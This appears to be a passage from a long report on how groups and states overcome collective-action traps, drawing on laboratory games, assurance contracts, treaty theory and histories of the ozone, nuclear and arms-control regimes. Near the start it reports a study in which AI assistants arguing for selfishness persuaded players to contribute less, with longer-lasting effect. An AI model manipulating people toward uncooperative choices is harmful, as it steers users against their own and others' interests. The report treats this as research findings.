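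Players didn't have to keep their pledges, but on average they nearly did. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that this depends on knowing the threshold. When it was known, 98 per cent of their players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with only 18 per cent when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Talk in the laboratory seems to work much as theory predicts, by helping people who already want to cooperate if others will. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar pattern, in which messages between players helped the cooperative ones keep contributing after a group had fallen behind but didn't change the behaviour of free riders.

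Communication can also reduce cooperation. In Møller, Galdeman and colleagues' *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), 1,283 people played in groups of about five for a bonus of up to $2.50. In each of five rounds, each player received ten tokens, and the group had to contribute an average of six per player or face an 80 per cent chance of losing the rest. Some players chatted with an AI assistant before deciding how much to contribute. Assistants that argued for cooperation raised contributions and success rates, but the effect faded after the first few rounds. Assistants that argued for selfishness lowered both by more, and the effect lasted much longer.

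### Voting for people who can't vote

In all of these games the people who pay are also the people who benefit. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) separated the two groups. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20 and convert them into money. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another five players, who have an 80 per cent chance of arriving. If they take more, everyone who comes later gets nothing. A selfish player always does best by taking 20.

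When players chose individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10. However, only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none lasted to the fourth generation. In another 20 pools, the five players voted on how much each of them should take, and each received the median vote. All 20 of these pools survived.

Simple probability explains much of the difference. If 68 per cent of people will take exactly 10 and the rest will take more, the chance that all five members of a random group take 10 is about 15 per cent, while the chance that at least three do is 81 per cent. Voting also raised the share who chose restraint to 88 per cent, because people who voted for it did not have to fear that another member would take 20. By the same calculation, a group would then have a majority for restraint 99 times in 100.

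The vote had to bind everyone to be effective. Hauser's team also tried a version in which three players followed the median of their own votes and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' actual decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three. Letting players punish each other is a weaker remedy, which Lohse and Waichman (2020) found only partially successful in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*.

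*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) tested whether voting still works when players don't know the exact limit. In a similar game, 415 people played online for a bonus of up to $1. The limit was always 40 units, but some groups knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. With voting, 28 of the 32 groups that knew the limit left a full pool, as did 22 of the 26 that didn't. Without voting, only two of 12 and three of 13 did. These results are encouraging, but a group that didn't know the limit and took 40 units counted as a success even though, as far as its members knew, they were taking a serious gamble with other people's money.

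### From students to states and firms

Barrett and Dannenberg's results should transfer better than the voting results. They depend on incentives that any self-interested player would face, so they don't require governments to resemble students. The voting results depend on most people being generous to strangers. A company answerable to its shareholders may not be, and its board could defend taking 20 units as doing its job. A computer also enforced every vote, and states have no comparable enforcer. Their situation is closer to the partial vote, in which some players ignore the result.

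The stakes in these experiments are tiny. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that the size of the stakes makes little difference to behaviour, but that evidence comes from comparing small sums with slightly larger ones. Players also lose only money, while a government that restrains itself may worry about being conquered. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution because their players faced a known threshold and real countries don't.

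Most of these experiments also leave out domestic politics. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. Balmford's team cites later work by Milinski and colleagues in which electing representatives reduced overall cooperation. Democracy may therefore not protect the future when voters elect someone to bargain for them, as it did when everyone voted directly on the amount.

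The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a ten-round game by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti in which even repeated damage didn't reliably strengthen collective action. Taiwan and South Korea did learn from earlier epidemics, but each could protect its own people without waiting for other countries.

Replacing the students with AI models doesn't make the game more like real negotiations. Huynh and colleagues had five models play it at risks from zero to certainty. Four contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four contributed even at zero, when contributing could only lose them money. Their groups often succeeded, but mostly for reasons other than the risk.

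### When nobody knows where the threshold is

No one knows how capable an AI system must be, or how many laboratories must handle a dangerous pathogen, before a catastrophe becomes likely. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that fear of crossing a threshold will not keep a group cooperating when its members don't know where the threshold is, even if they all accept that it exists.

Their formula gives some reason for hope, because a larger loss makes more uncertainty tolerable. If players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the boundary would rise from 15.8 chips to 158, and buying every chip would be an equilibrium even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Extinction is a much greater loss, so a government that gave it full weight might pay for precautions under very wide uncertainty. Nobody has tested this in a laboratory, and it's hard to see how they could. Doubt about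 whether the danger is real lowers the boundary. If players saw only one chance in ten that the €15 loss was real, it would fall to 1.6 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need to create their own penalties, since the threat of disaster deters people only when they know where the threshold is. Countries can use a treaty to set a clear limit and punish anyone who crosses it, though the limit may be in the wrong place. The experiments give some reason to worry about where negotiators would put it. Only 29 per cent of the players who faced a threshold between 100 and 200 proposed buying 200 chips, and most of the Australian groups settled near the middle of their range, where they had roughly an even chance of disaster.

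## Ways to change an equilibrium

A treaty can include a penalty that makes cheating less profitable. Other devices leave the profits unchanged and change what people expect of each other or who gets to decide. Which device helps depends on why the group is stuck. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses the example of a flooding town to show that a group can be stuck for two reasons at once.

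The river will flood the town unless the townspeople raise a dike to six feet, and a lower dike is useless. Someone who works on a dike that the others don't finish loses 100. If the others do finish it, he gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying at home. He therefore stays at home whatever he expects the others to do. If he thinks they won't come, he is afraid of wasting his effort, and if he thinks they will, he free rides. Even a town full of people who would never free ride could flood if none of them knew that about the others.

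### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

The mayor can remove the fear of wasted effort with an assurance contract, by calling a meeting and promising that no work will start unless enough people turn up. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work the same way, returning everyone's money if a project misses its target. An assurance contract doesn't stop free riding, because someone who stays at home while enough others turn up still gets 950. The mayor can prevent this by starting work only if everybody in town signs up, since a single refusal would then lead to a flood. But nobody signing is still an equilibrium, because people won't walk to the town hall for a meeting they expect to fail.

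Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which pays people who pledged money for a public good if the pledges fall short. In his example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), ten people each value a public good at $100, and it costs $800. An entrepreneur offers to produce it if all ten pay $80. If anyone refuses, the entrepreneur returns the money and gives $5 to everyone who pledged.

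| | The other nine pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You pledge | $20 | $5 |
| You refuse | $0 | $0 |

Pledging is better in both columns, so your choice doesn't depend on what you expect your neighbours to do. If all ten people see this, they all pledge and the entrepreneur pays no bonus. Without the bonus, even $1 worth of trouble in signing would deter anyone who expected the contract to fail. The entrepreneur could also charge $95 and make a profit of $150, though Tabarrok expects competition to push the price down to cost. In a 2017 experiment, Cason and Zubrickas found that refund bonuses increased the supply of public goods.

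The main weakness is that the entrepreneur has to know what the good is worth to each person. If one of the ten values it at only $60, that person refuses, and the entrepreneur owes the others $45. Asking for fewer than ten pledges avoids this but lets people free ride again. Tabarrok also considers the case where people's values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, say $100, and each person knows only their own. The most profitable contract then needs about half the people to accept, and it succeeds only half the time even if the good costs nothing to produce. His formulas imply an expected profit of at most about $200 from 100 people and $2,000 from 10,000, although the good is worth $5,000 to the first group and $500,000 to the second. For this reason, the LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* is pessimistic about raising large sums, unless somebody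 can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

A government or a charity could accept losses that an entrepreneur wouldn't, but two other problems matter more for rival states. First, the table assumes that nobody gains from a neighbour's loss, and a state that would rather keep its lead than see everyone safe won't give it up for a small bonus. Second, the entrepreneur can collect the $80 before starting work, but a state that promises twenty years of restraint can sign and then break its word. These contracts therefore suit goods that people can pay for in advance, such as a vaccine fund or a search for asteroids.

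A conditional commitment, a promise that binds only if named others act too, can cover conduct as well as money. Suppose a country that cuts its pollution loses 3, and each of two countries, including the one that cuts, gains 2. Neither will cut alone. If each promises to match the other's cuts one for one, each loses 3 and gains 4, so both cut. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyses such promises and finds that they are merely "cheap talk" if both countries are free to take them back. It relies on the custom in international law that treaties bind the countries that sign them. That custom is needed in a prisoner's dilemma like this one, but not in an assurance game.

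### Tariffs that grow with the membership

States can use trade to hold each other to a promise. Suppose 101 states each decide whether to join a treaty. A state that joins loses 5 and gains 1 from its own efforts, which also give every other state 0.1. If all the states join, each is 6 better off. But joining always leaves a state 4 worse off than staying out, so none joins.

Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and that an outsider loses 0.1 for each member. An outsider then loses 4 when 40 others have joined and 10 when all 100 have. The table leaves out the benefit of other states' efforts, which a state gets whether or not it joins. In the last two columns, outsiders retaliate, so a member also loses 0.1 for each outsider.

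| Others who have joined | Join | Stay out | Join, with retaliation | Stay out, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 40 | −4 | −4 | −10 | −4 |
| 70 | −4 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| 100 | −4 | −10 | −4 | −10 |

Without retaliation, a state does better to join the treaty once more than 40 others have joined, and each new member strengthens the penalty for staying out. If membership is below that tipping point, members do better to leave, and the penalty weakens with each departure. The two stable outcomes are therefore a treaty with no members and a treaty with all 101 states. Negotiators can avoid the risk of starting too small by specifying that the treaty binds nobody until 42 states have ratified it. If this works, every state joins and no trade is lost.

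Retaliation moves the tipping point from 40 to 70. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) show that with retaliation the tipping point is always more than half of the other states, so a state that thinks the others are as likely to stay out as to join should stay out. They criticise the economist William Nordhaus's 2015 proposal for a "climate club" with tariffs because it assumes that outsiders would agree in advance not to retaliate. That promise isn't credible, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects others to retaliate.

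They also tested the idea on students in groups of five, with 20 groups in each version. The groups first played an ordinary public-goods game, then voted four times on whether to link it to trade. In one version, a single player could impose the link on everyone. In another, the link needed enough votes to reach the tipping point, which was four of the five when gains from trade were small, and those who voted for it had to contribute. All 20 groups tried the link at the first vote when one player could impose it, compared with eight when it took four votes. But the groups that linked by joint decision contributed between 97 and 100 per cent of what they could, while the others contributed between 58 and 72 per cent. By the last vote, 15 of the 20 groups in each version were using the link.

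A failed attempt also did lasting damage. In 15 of the 18 cases where players acting unilaterally failed to coordinate, the group either kept failing or gave up on the link. It seems better to wait for enough members than to start without them. Barrett makes a similar point in a presentation on climate agreements, describing the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination".

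Payments can bring in the first members. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that, in its model, the best policy is to reward cooperation while it is rare and switch to penalties once it is common. In the example above, without retaliation, a sponsor would have to pay the first state just over 4 to join, the second 3.9, and so on. Paying the first 41 would take about 82 in total, and the tariffs would then bring in the rest. Full membership is worth 606 to the 101 states together, far more than the sponsor would spend, but each state would prefer another to pay.

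Tariffs also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Tariffs may also be too weak. If each state lost 12 instead of 4 by holding back, joining would not be worthwhile however many members there were. A government that thinks a technology will decide who dominates the world could easily value the technology more than its trade.

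### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Without tariffs, the only threat treaty members can make against a state that leaves is to end their own cooperation. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what treaties can achieve when no outside authority enforces them. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) presents a simpler version of the theory that needs only arithmetic.

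Suppose each of five countries can make an effort that costs it 4 and gives 3 to every country, including itself. If all five do so, each ends up with 15 − 4 = 11. If one leaves, the other four get 8 each by carrying on and nothing by stopping, so they carry on. The country that left gets 12, one more than before. The same happens with four members and with three. When only two are left, the threat to stop works. If one leaves, the other would lose 1 by carrying on alone, so it stops, and the country that left gets nothing instead of 2. The treaty ends up with two members who get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each.

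A treaty with many members can hold if it achieves very little. In another of Barrett's examples, 150 countries each spend 149 to give every country 1, so each receives 150 and gains 1. If one leaves, the other 149 would only break even by carrying on, so their threat to stop is credible and all 150 stay in. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett as predicting that treaties will be "either broad but shallow, or deep but narrow".

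The evidence roughly fits. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911, which the United States, Russia, Japan and the United Kingdom (for Canada) signed. Hunting at sea had nearly wiped out the seals. The treaty banned it, and in return the United States and Russia, where the seals bred, gave Japan and Canada a share of the pelts. If the members couldn't agree on a remedy after a violation, any of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice, which would have left them all worse off. The International Plant Protection Convention, by contrast, had 81 signatories and required little more of them than a national agency that could issue certificates and regulate plant imports.

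A shallow treaty can be better than a deep one because more countries may join it. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) describes a standard model in which at most three countries join if members fully count each other's interests when they set their contributions. If they give those interests a tenth of the weight, up to 21 can join. Each of the 21 contributes as much as each of the three would have, so the total is seven times as large. Harstad adds that real countries differ too much for the pattern to hold exactly.

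This is encouraging for pollution but less so for a danger with a threshold. If 21 countries each slightly slow their work on a dangerous technology, they may only delay crossing the threshold a little. Barrett's more pessimistic result doesn't directly apply either, because he assumes that each extra member adds the same benefit. If a single departure brought back the whole danger, the remaining members would have no reason to keep complying, so their threat to stop would be credible and a large treaty could hold. A small treaty may also be enough when only two or three states can build the technology. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation if they expect to keep dealing with each other and care enough about the future.

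### Seeing whether others keep their word

Barrett thinks that persuading countries to join an agreement is harder than getting them to comply afterwards. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so any threat that stops members leaving should also stop them cheating. Harstad suspects the opposite, because members can adjust at once to a country that never joins, but they go on cooperating with a cheat until they notice. Who is right depends largely on how quickly members detect cheating.

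The repeated prisoner's dilemma described at the start can show how much monitoring a promise needs. Each side scores 3 a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a side that cheats a cooperator scores 4. Suppose each side can detect cheating only through inspectors, and cooperation ends for good once they find any. With a 60 per cent chance of another round, honesty is the better strategy only if the inspectors have at least a two-thirds chance of catching a cheat in each round. With a 90 per cent chance of another round, an 11 per cent chance of catching a cheat is enough, because a cheat who escapes once will probably face many more inspections.

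If cheating yielded 12 a round instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch every violation immediately, even with a 90 per cent chance of another round. If it yielded more than 12, even perfect inspection wouldn't be enough to deter it. Monitoring can therefore support deep cuts in fishing or missiles, where one year's cheating brings a modest gain. It is much weaker against a technology that could give whoever develops it first a permanent advantage, unless inspectors can find the work well before it is finished.

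False alarms are a further difficulty. Suppose a state cheats in one year out of a hundred, and inspectors raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when it cheats and 5 per cent of the years when it doesn't. Only about 15 per cent of alarms are then genuine, so a treaty that collapsed at the first alarm would usually collapse when the state had not cheated. If a second, independent team of equal skill also raises the alarm, the chance that the state has cheated rises to about 77 per cent. An agreement should therefore respond to a first alarm with another inspection, and save harsh penalties for later.

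States also have a legitimate reason to refuse inspectors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to an enemy. The fur seal treaty avoided this problem because officials who boarded a suspected hunting ship learned little about its country's navy, whereas an inspector inside a weapons laboratory learns a great deal. The most useful verification methods therefore establish a narrow fact, such as whether a particular machine is running, and reveal nothing else.

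### Rules made by the people who use them

Many readers took Hardin's remedy for overgrazing to mean rules from a central government. In reply, Elinor Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted with others that had failed. In 1990 she published eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. One is clear boundaries, which define who may use the resource. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* also lists "monitors, who actively audit biophysical conditions and user behavior". Penalties start small, so that someone who breaks a rule once, perhaps by accident or in a bad year, has a reason to follow the rules again.

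In *Learning from regulatory failure*, a 2024 experiment based on one of Ostrom's principles, 96 per cent of groups agreed on a plan to conserve a shared resource, but only about a third set up any way to enforce it. The median score was 398 tokens in groups with enforcement and 358 in those without. The groups chose whether to set up penalties, so those that did may have been better at cooperating to begin with.

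Ostrom's cases had advantages that global cases lack. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) examined whether each of her principles also applies to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. A local resource has at most a few thousand users, who live with the damage they cause, share a culture, and can learn from mistakes because the fish stocks or grass recover. A global resource has millions or billions of users, much of the harm falls on other continents or later generations, and, as Stern notes, there is only one planet to learn from.

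| Ostrom's principle | Does it carry over? | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Define who may use the resource, and its limits | No | Everyone uses the climate, and it has no edges |
| Fit the rules to local conditions | Possibly | Nobody can easily enforce rules worldwide |
| Let most users help to make the rules | Yes | There are too many users, and the science is difficult |
| Make monitors answer to the users | Yes | Monitors must work across many jurisdictions |
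| Start with small penalties and increase them | Yes | Few bodies have authority to penalise anyone |
| Settle disputes cheaply | Yes | The parties share no political system |
| Have outside authorities let users make rules | Yes | Local users may push costs onto others |
| Build institutions in layers | Yes | Local bodies need help, and ways to learn from each other |

He added four principles: invest in science, combine it with broad public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. He concluded that Ostrom's list has "considerable external validity" but needs changes.

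That seems right as a guide to what a good global institution would look like, but it is weak evidence that anyone can build one. Ostrom derived her principles from many successes and failures. Stern says that global commons don't offer many successes to learn from, so his "yes" means that a principle is still a good idea. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues more optimistically that the underlying logic of cooperation is similar at both scales. If so, states should at least be able to adopt some of the methods used to manage local commons.

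In one respect, frontier AI is more like a fishery than the climate is. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable systems, few enough to watch each other and bargain. But most of the people they could harm have no part in that bargain, and a mistake might leave no one to learn from it. The speed of change is also a problem. Ostrom herself accepts, in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (written with Dietz and Stern), that local arrangements that have lasted for centuries often fail when conditions change rapidly.

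The same article recommends "complex, redundant, and layered institutions". Redundancy helps only if the institutions oversee the same projects. Suppose three independent regulators each catch 80 per cent of the unsafe projects they review. If all three review every project, only 0.8 per cent of the unsafe ones get through. If each covers a third of the world, 20 per cent get through, and more will once developers learn which regulator is the most careless and move to its territory.

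### One authority over everyone

A world government could in principle end any prisoner's dilemma between states by punishing whichever state defected. The best-known modern argument for something close to one is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, but it can't put a ball back after drawing it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

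He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone condemns, no body can reliably stop states from harming each other, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy the world if they could. Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

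If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that is 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If the police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would still succeed. For an even chance that nobody succeeded, the police would have to stop more than 99.99 per cent. No police force today comes close, so Bostrom considers a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers look into anything suspicious. Surveillance within each country could deal with lone attackers, but dangers from states themselves, such as an arms race in which striking first is safe, would also need effective global governance.

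Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't recommend building such a system today. He acknowledges that a state which prepares the equipment for total surveillance takes a risk even if it never means to switch it on. By his definition, a tyranny that nobody could overthrow is an existential catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the example of freer and richer neighbours undermined past tyrannies, and that a world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a global totalitarian government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and 25 per cent if the number fell to one.

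The argument depends largely on how long the other dangers will last. Suppose that Caplan's 25 per cent is right, that a lasting tyranny counts as equal to extinction, and that a world authority would cut other existential risks from 15 per cent a century to 5. If those risks end after one century, the chance of some catastrophe is 15 per cent without the authority and about 29 per cent with it. If they continue for ten centuries, the chance is about 80 per cent without it and 55 per cent with it. All these inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how people who agree about the danger of tyranny can disagree about world government. Someone who expects better defences to end the dangerous period soon should be much more reluctant to create a power that might be permanent.

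States would also have to agree to create the authority, which is a collective-action problem at least as hard as the ones it is meant to solve. A state that feared losing its independence might fight to prevent the authority's creation. A more limited body could be enough when a danger depends on something scarce and easy to find, such as enriched uranium or very large computing centres, because inspectors can watch a few sites without watching everyone. Such inspections would not work against the bomb Bostrom imagines, which anyone could build in a kitchen.

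### Which device for which trap

| Trap | What can break it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Each side would cooperate if it could count on the others | A pledge or treaty that binds nobody until enough have signed | No essential member who prefers failure |
| People free ride on something they could pay for in advance | A dominant assurance contract | Knowing roughly what it is worth to each person |
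| A few rivals in a repeated prisoner's dilemma | Inspection, with a threat to stop cooperating | Finding violations before they pay off |
| Many states in a prisoner's dilemma | Trade restrictions that start at a minimum membership | Trade worth more than the gain from staying out |
| One reluctant state can undo everyone's work | Compensation and inspection | Somebody willing to pay |
| Neighbours overuse a resource they share | Their own rules, monitors and small penalties | Time to learn, and a government that doesn't interfere |
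| Almost anyone could cause a catastrophe | Policing that prevents nearly every attempt | Reliable limits on the police |

Real problems usually need several of these together. In the version of the 101-state example with retaliation, negotiators would want a clause that brought the treaty into force at 72 members, inspectors to check compliance, and tariffs to make leaving expensive. The hardest case is a pair of rivals who would each race whatever the other did, trade little, and can't inspect each other's laboratories. Of the options in the table, only an authority that both had to accept would help them until inspection improves or one of them changes how much it values winning.

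## What past international efforts achieved

Governments and scientists have tried most of these devices against real dangers, usually combining several. The table compares eight attempts, with results as of December 2026.

| Effort | Who had to act | What made it worthwhile | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Makers and users of chemicals that destroy ozone | Trade limits, substitutes, money for poorer countries | Anyone who measured the air | 99.5% of the chemicals gone |
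| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Every state able to build a bomb | Allies' protection, civil nuclear technology | International inspectors | Nine nuclear states |
| American–Russian arms treaties | Two states | Each side's cuts depended on the other's | Satellites and inspectors | Deep cuts, but the last treaty has lapsed |
| Smallpox eradication | Every country with the disease | An end to vaccination | Search teams | No cases since 1978 |
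| Asteroid survey | One capable country | Its own safety, at a low price | Other astronomers | Over 90% of the largest found |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Every state | Little military need for the weapons | Nobody | A huge secret Soviet programme |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Every state | Vaccines in return for virus samples | Nobody with power to enforce it | Not in force |
| Ban on mirror life | A few laboratories | Fear of what it could do | Colleagues and funders | Nobody has made it |

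### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. According to the OECD, the United States banned CFCs in non-essential sprays in 1978, and British scientists presented evidence of a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. The protocol took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption, so no country risked acting almost alone.

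The United States would have gained even by acting alone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If other countries joined in, the benefits to Americans rose to $3,575 billion at the same cost. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol limiting greenhouse gases, which the United States never ratified. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that Kyoto would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Sunstein adds that because greenhouse gases accumulate, the United States and China wouldn't have greatly reduced the problem even by ending their emissions entirely.

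The American government still needed some persuading. Pielke (2012) cites the history by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, in which scientists and officials from several agencies pushed for international controls despite resistance from the White House. The calculations supported action, but someone had to do them and then persuade colleagues.

Other countries had a different reason to join, because members couldn't trade CFCs, or products that used them, with countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the market left to outsiders shrank with each new member, until they had little choice but to join. The treaty is now one of the few that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

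Poorer countries needed incentives as well as a threat. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Poorer countries also got ten more years to switch.

There were few good substitutes for CFCs when negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began, although people often say the treaty worked because substitutes were cheap. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and stepped it up again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. A few large companies could expect to sell the replacements, so a ban that applied to all their competitors threatened them less than a ban in one country.

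Governments report their own production, and scientists can check those reports by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Research cited by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman traced much of the increase to China. Emissions fell soon after the discovery became public. Detecting the increase took about five years, and researchers could trace the gas largely because South Korea and Japan had measuring stations nearby. Illegal factories in a region without such stations would be harder to find.

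The results are still impressive. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without controls on ozone-destroying substances, in which two thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared by 2065. Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of these substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. *Repair delayed*, an article by Down To Earth (2026), reports new research showing that recovery could take up to a decade longer because of space debris and emissions of chemicals that the treaty allows as ingredients for other products. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes to unusual weather. It would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-destroying chemicals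 in the air were as high as in 2000.

Members have since extended the Montreal Protocol to climate change, which it wasn't designed to address. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 commits countries to cutting HFCs, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of them peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. In 2008 Barrett had recommended splitting the climate problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases. The amendment roughly follows that approach, and it has done better than his critics might have expected.

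Funding and monitoring are now causing strain. Before the members met in November 2026, their expert panel estimated that the fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The members agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new and $335 million was carried over. At the 2025 meeting, the United States had called the previous budget too high and doubted that the fund would spend much more than half of it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. The amount carried over suggests that its objections had some merit.

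Monitoring is more worrying. Measurements of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, still don't match what governments report, and the Ozone Secretariat says members couldn't agree on arrangements for new measuring stations. In July, members faced the possibility of their first vote in the treaty's 40-year history, over a seat on the committee that deals with countries that break the rules.

### Keeping the bomb to nine countries

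In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in exchange for access to civil nuclear technology.

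Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly enough for one bomb. But in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They missed it because they mostly checked what Iraq had declared. Since 1997 the agency has asked countries to accept a stronger agreement that also lets inspectors into undeclared places.

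Detecting a violation doesn't by itself stop it. In 1992 inspectors caught North Korea giving false figures for its plutonium, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders knew less about its nuclear programme than before, however much the bombing had damaged it.

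It is hard to say how much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves. Countries that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign, while India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all built one. The United States also had its own reasons to limit the number of nuclear states. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on its protection, to give up weapons programmes. Countries such as Germany and Japan had less need for a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them with its own. The treaty probably helped by making a secret programme riskier and by assuring each country that its neighbours weren't building a bomb.

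### Two arsenals and the end of New START

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The United States and Russia made nearly all of those cuts, partly under treaties and partly because the Cold War had ended.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile, and their hosts opened it with the warheads hidden under covers. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the weapons worked, and states are most willing to allow this kind of narrow verification. Both sides relied on satellites for much of the remaining monitoring.

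Small violations also offered little advantage. A side that hid 50 extra warheads would have had about 3 per cent more than its limit, and it still couldn't have destroyed the other's submarines. Either side could have responded to cheating long before it became decisive.

The pandemic stopped inspections under New START in 2020. In 2021 the United States and Russia used the only extension the treaty allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, President Trump called for a new and better one instead of prolonging the old limits. A few days later Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within them for as long as the United States did.

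That promise is conditional, and no inspectors verify it. Both countries have warheads in storage that they could put on existing missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists has estimated that each could roughly double its deployed arsenal this way. The promise may hold in an assurance game, but each government now has to judge the other's arsenal using satellites and spies.

A new treaty also has to deal with China, which had about 600 warheads in 2025 and has refused to join talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Suppose the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wanted as many as the United States. No pair of numbers would satisfy both. If they started with 1,550 each and China had 600, the United States would build up to 2,150, Russia would match it, and the United States would then want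 2,750. Some American strategists do want a larger force to deter two rivals at once, but the Biden administration denied that the United States needed to outnumber them combined, so an agreement is possible in principle.

### Smallpox and asteroids

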